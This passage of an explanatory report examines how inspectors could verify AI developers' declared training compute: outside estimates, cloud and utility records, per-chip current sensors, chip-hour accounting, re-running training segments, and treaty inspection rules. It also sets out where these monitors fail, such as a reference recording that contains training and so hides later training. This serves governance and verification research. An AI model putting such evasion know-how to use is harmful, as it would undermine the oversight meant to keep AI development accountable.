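Calibration would help with compute, but not for as long. If a developer let inspectors measure one training run exactly, estimators could correct their bias for that developer's other models. The 1988 measurements improved even the estimates of tests from years before, because the rock under a test site stays the same. Training methods change quickly. At the rates of progress given earlier, the compute developers need for the same performance falls by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5 each year. An estimator who relied on a year-old calibration without allowing for this could be wrong by more than the factor of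 2 that seismologists started with.

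## What further access would settle a disputed figure?

A developer's own records of its training tokens or chip-hours could cut the error factor of a typical outside estimate from 3.6 to 1.3 or less. That would settle most disputes with an honest developer. Closer access would add little precision, but it would let inspectors rely less on the developer's word. The strongest check would combine re-running random parts of the training with an account of everything else the chips did, but much of the technology for that isn't ready.

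### What the proposals expect of remote evidence

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly use remote evidence to decide where to look and what to ask. They differ on how much more that evidence can do. Wasil and colleagues (2024) were the most optimistic. Five of their ten methods need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They thought these could plausibly detect large AI facilities, partly because their heat is hard to mask. Checking a developer's training records would still require an inspection.

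*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in June 2025, is less optimistic about remote detection, so it favors tracking chips. It argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but chips that reliably report their own location need better security first.

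A month later, Baker and colleagues treated satellite images and public information only as supplements because each was too limited or too easy to get around. They suggested that after an ambiguous finding, the inspecting side could ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand a more intrusive check on a narrow point. After that, it could demand a temporary shutdown of the chips or impose partial penalties. An outside estimate of compute is usually strong enough to justify only the request for clarification.

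*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into MIRI's draft treaty. Scher also co-wrote *Mechanisms*, so the two proposals aren't independent. The treaty would require continuous on-site monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and use national intelligence to look for undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

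Under the draft treaty, credible information about a suspected site could lead to a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours. The treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Parshall's random search for small sites would take thousands of inspections, so remote evidence would have to identify a particular building unless domestic authorities did most of the searching.

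Under the treaty, if inspectors can't establish what the chips at a declared site are doing, the operator must switch them off.

### A twofold disagreement

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run, just below California's threshold, and an outsider estimates 1.8 × 10^26 from the developer's chip holdings. With an error factor of 3.6, the estimate is compatible with the declaration. By the detection calculation in the previous section, an estimate needs an error factor of about 1.5 or less to have a 90% chance of detecting a twofold understatement.

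The table lists further evidence roughly in order of intrusiveness. The error factors come from the ranges in earlier sections and apply only if the evidence is genuine.

| Evidence | Doubt it removes | Error factor left | Whom inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and token counts for every stage | Size of the model and amount of training | 1.1 | Developer |
| Chip-hours and number format | Share of chips used and length of the run | 1.3 | Developer |
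| Cloud bills | Total chips rented | 3.5 | Cloud company |
| Cloud allocation logs | Which chips the run used, and for how long | 1.3 | Cloud company |
| Utility records | How much the site's chips were running | 1.7 | Utility, and developer for chip type and number format |
| Fast meter on the computers' power supply | Cooling overhead and time spent training | 1.3–1.5 | Developer for chip type and number format |
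| Sensors on individual chips | Which chips did undeclared work, and when | 1.3 | Whoever oversaw the sensors' calibration |
| Account of all chip-hours | Whether other runs are missing | 1.3 | Developer, for any entries that inspectors don't check |
| Re-running random parts | Whether the declared training took place | 1.1 | Inspectors' own computers |

Most of the gain in precision comes from the developer's first disclosure. With chip-hours, outsiders no longer have to guess what share of the research chips went to one run, which is the weakest part of their estimate, and only the utilisation remains uncertain. Token counts remove the need to estimate utilisation as well. Having both figures also allows the consistency check used for DeepSeek-V3, although consistent figures can still be false.

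### Records held by other companies

A cloud company's records are useful because someone other than the developer keeps them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits in which cloud companies calculate how many FLOP each customer used. Each cloud company would apply the hardware-based formula to its allocation logs and bills, compare the sum with the total chip-hours it had billed, and report twice a year. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it would assume a default value or infer one from power use.

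Bills alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because they don't show how many of the rented chips were used for this run. Allocation logs would be much more useful if they showed that number. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They note that companies could falsify the records, and that cloud providers would need to share data about customers who rent from more than one provider.

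Utility records are harder to interpret. If the run used at least half of a site's electricity and inspectors know the chip type and number format, the estimate still has an error factor of about 1.7, slightly too large to settle a twofold disagreement. A meter that takes frequent readings on the circuits feeding the computers excludes the electricity used for cooling and may show which days training took place.

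Employees can also confirm a figure, and interviewing them needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Many of them presumably know roughly how large their model's training run was. Interviews may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know the details.

### Sensors on individual chips

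A sensor on each chip could show whether that chip did only the work its operator had declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this by clamping a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of the chip idling, running models, training them and doing non-AI work. Software that had learned only from recordings of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and idling) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training.

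On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had mixed in with text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated ones, since a large training run should set off thousands of sensors together, but that works only if false alarms on different chips are mostly independent. The chip spent less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours generating text, so the false-alarm rate for a busy site is poorly known.

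The monitor's weak point is the reference recording that defines normal work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the failure is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But if the recording contains training, the monitor can miss later training while raising no alarms on permitted work, so an absence of alarms doesn't prove that the monitor works. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the permitted work.

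Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI programs also set off the monitor, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, as an anomaly is under nuclear safeguards. The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. A company that serves many models would need a reference for each kind of permitted work, and nobody has tested how well the method works with that many references.

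*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a secure processor beside each AI chip that, unlike a sensor of this kind, could count FLOP directly and avoid counting the same work twice. That would remove the need to guess utilisation, but the hardware would have to be secure against the company that owns it.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

All of this evidence concerns a run that inspectors already know about. To rule out other runs, they need the compute accounting described earlier, which subtracts verified work from the chip-hours available.

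At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8% of a year's chip-hours, assuming 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of those chip-hours. The share rises to more than 99.2% for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than 99.92% for the treaty's 10^24 limit. This includes time when chips were idle or broken, which the operator would have to prove.

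Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should have or used more power than they needed. Both tests require accurately predicting how fast each job could have run, which remains an open research problem. The researchers think external sensors are best suited to rules under which a small undeclared fraction of compute wouldn't matter much.

The A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues suggest how large that fraction could be. Their upper limit on undeclared work is 1.16 times the chip's peak capacity. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower that limit to 0.34, or only to about 1 if inspectors can't observe the chip's clock speed. Their lowest limit is 0.059. If that limit applied to the site with 100,000 H100s, undeclared work there could still reach 1.8 × 10^26 operations a year, which is more than California's threshold.

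### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test whether the declared training took place by repeating small parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, shows how this could work:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it saves the model at the start, a list of the data used, and the model at the end.
2. It publishes a digital fingerprint of these files, which commits it to them without revealing what they contain.
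3. Only then does a random draw select the segments to check, so the developer can't prepare for them.
4. The checker repeats the selected segments and measures how far each result is from the saved model, relative to how much the model changed during the segment.

The last comparison allows for small differences, because chips don't always reproduce a calculation exactly. If a fraction f of the segments is false and every false segment fails its check, the chance that k checks find at least one is

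P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If half the segments are false, checking five gives at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. If a tenth are false, the same chance requires 29 checks. Baker and colleagues warn that a segment might pass even though the developer never did the training, so inspectors would need further tests.

Re-running lets inspectors rely on their own calculation instead of the developer's word. Once they trust the sequence from the untrained model to the released one, they can count its operations to within about 10%. In the example, that would easily distinguish 9 × 10^25 FLOP from 1.8 × 10^26. They would still need the chip-hour accounts, because repeating declared work cannot uncover work the developer left out. More access would also not resolve a dispute over what to count, such as whether to include the compute used to train a reused base model.

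### Trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reason to resist much of this. Token counts reveal something about their methods, and re-running training requires the code, data and intermediate versions of the model, which a competitor would want. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the training site. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", where inspectors provide and secure the computers while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. The output could be as little as "pass" or "fail".

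That is a good answer for token counts and chip-hours, which an auditor can read without copying anything. It is less convincing for re-running, because two rival governments would both have to trust the same computers, something *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

The cost depends on the method. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments. Repeating 29 of them takes about 204,000 H100-hours, or $400,000 at two dollars an hour, compared with $140 million for the full run. A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in nine days. Storage is more difficult. At 12 bytes per parameter, each saved version of a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.2 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 12 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces this by sampling segments to check at intervals during the run and deleting the files for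 the rest.

Putting monitoring hardware on every chip would cost far more. Precise monitoring might require millions of sensors, although one per server rack would be enough if inspectors accepted a larger error. Replacing chips with inadequate built-in security would cost even more. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It therefore makes sense to start with records and interviews and reserve re-running for figures that remain in dispute.

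### When capable models need less compute

The more fundamental objection is that capable models may eventually need too little compute for anyone to monitor. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years and 10^22, the lowest level monitored under their treaty, in just over six. The cluster that inspectors need to find would shrink at the same rate, and if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough.

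Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

In reply, they propose restricting research that would make training more efficient and letting the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds. The research limits would be much more intrusive than counting FLOP, because inspectors would have to follow what researchers were working on. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring with external devices probably suits the early years of an agreement. They think it could last longer if society became better able to withstand misuse, since causing serious harm would then take more compute.

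The objection is strongest against a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. It matters less to a regulator that wants to identify the most advanced models, because developers with the most chips can apply the same efficiency gains to larger runs, though they may choose not to. According to Anthropic, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so even a verified figure would have left them below California's threshold.
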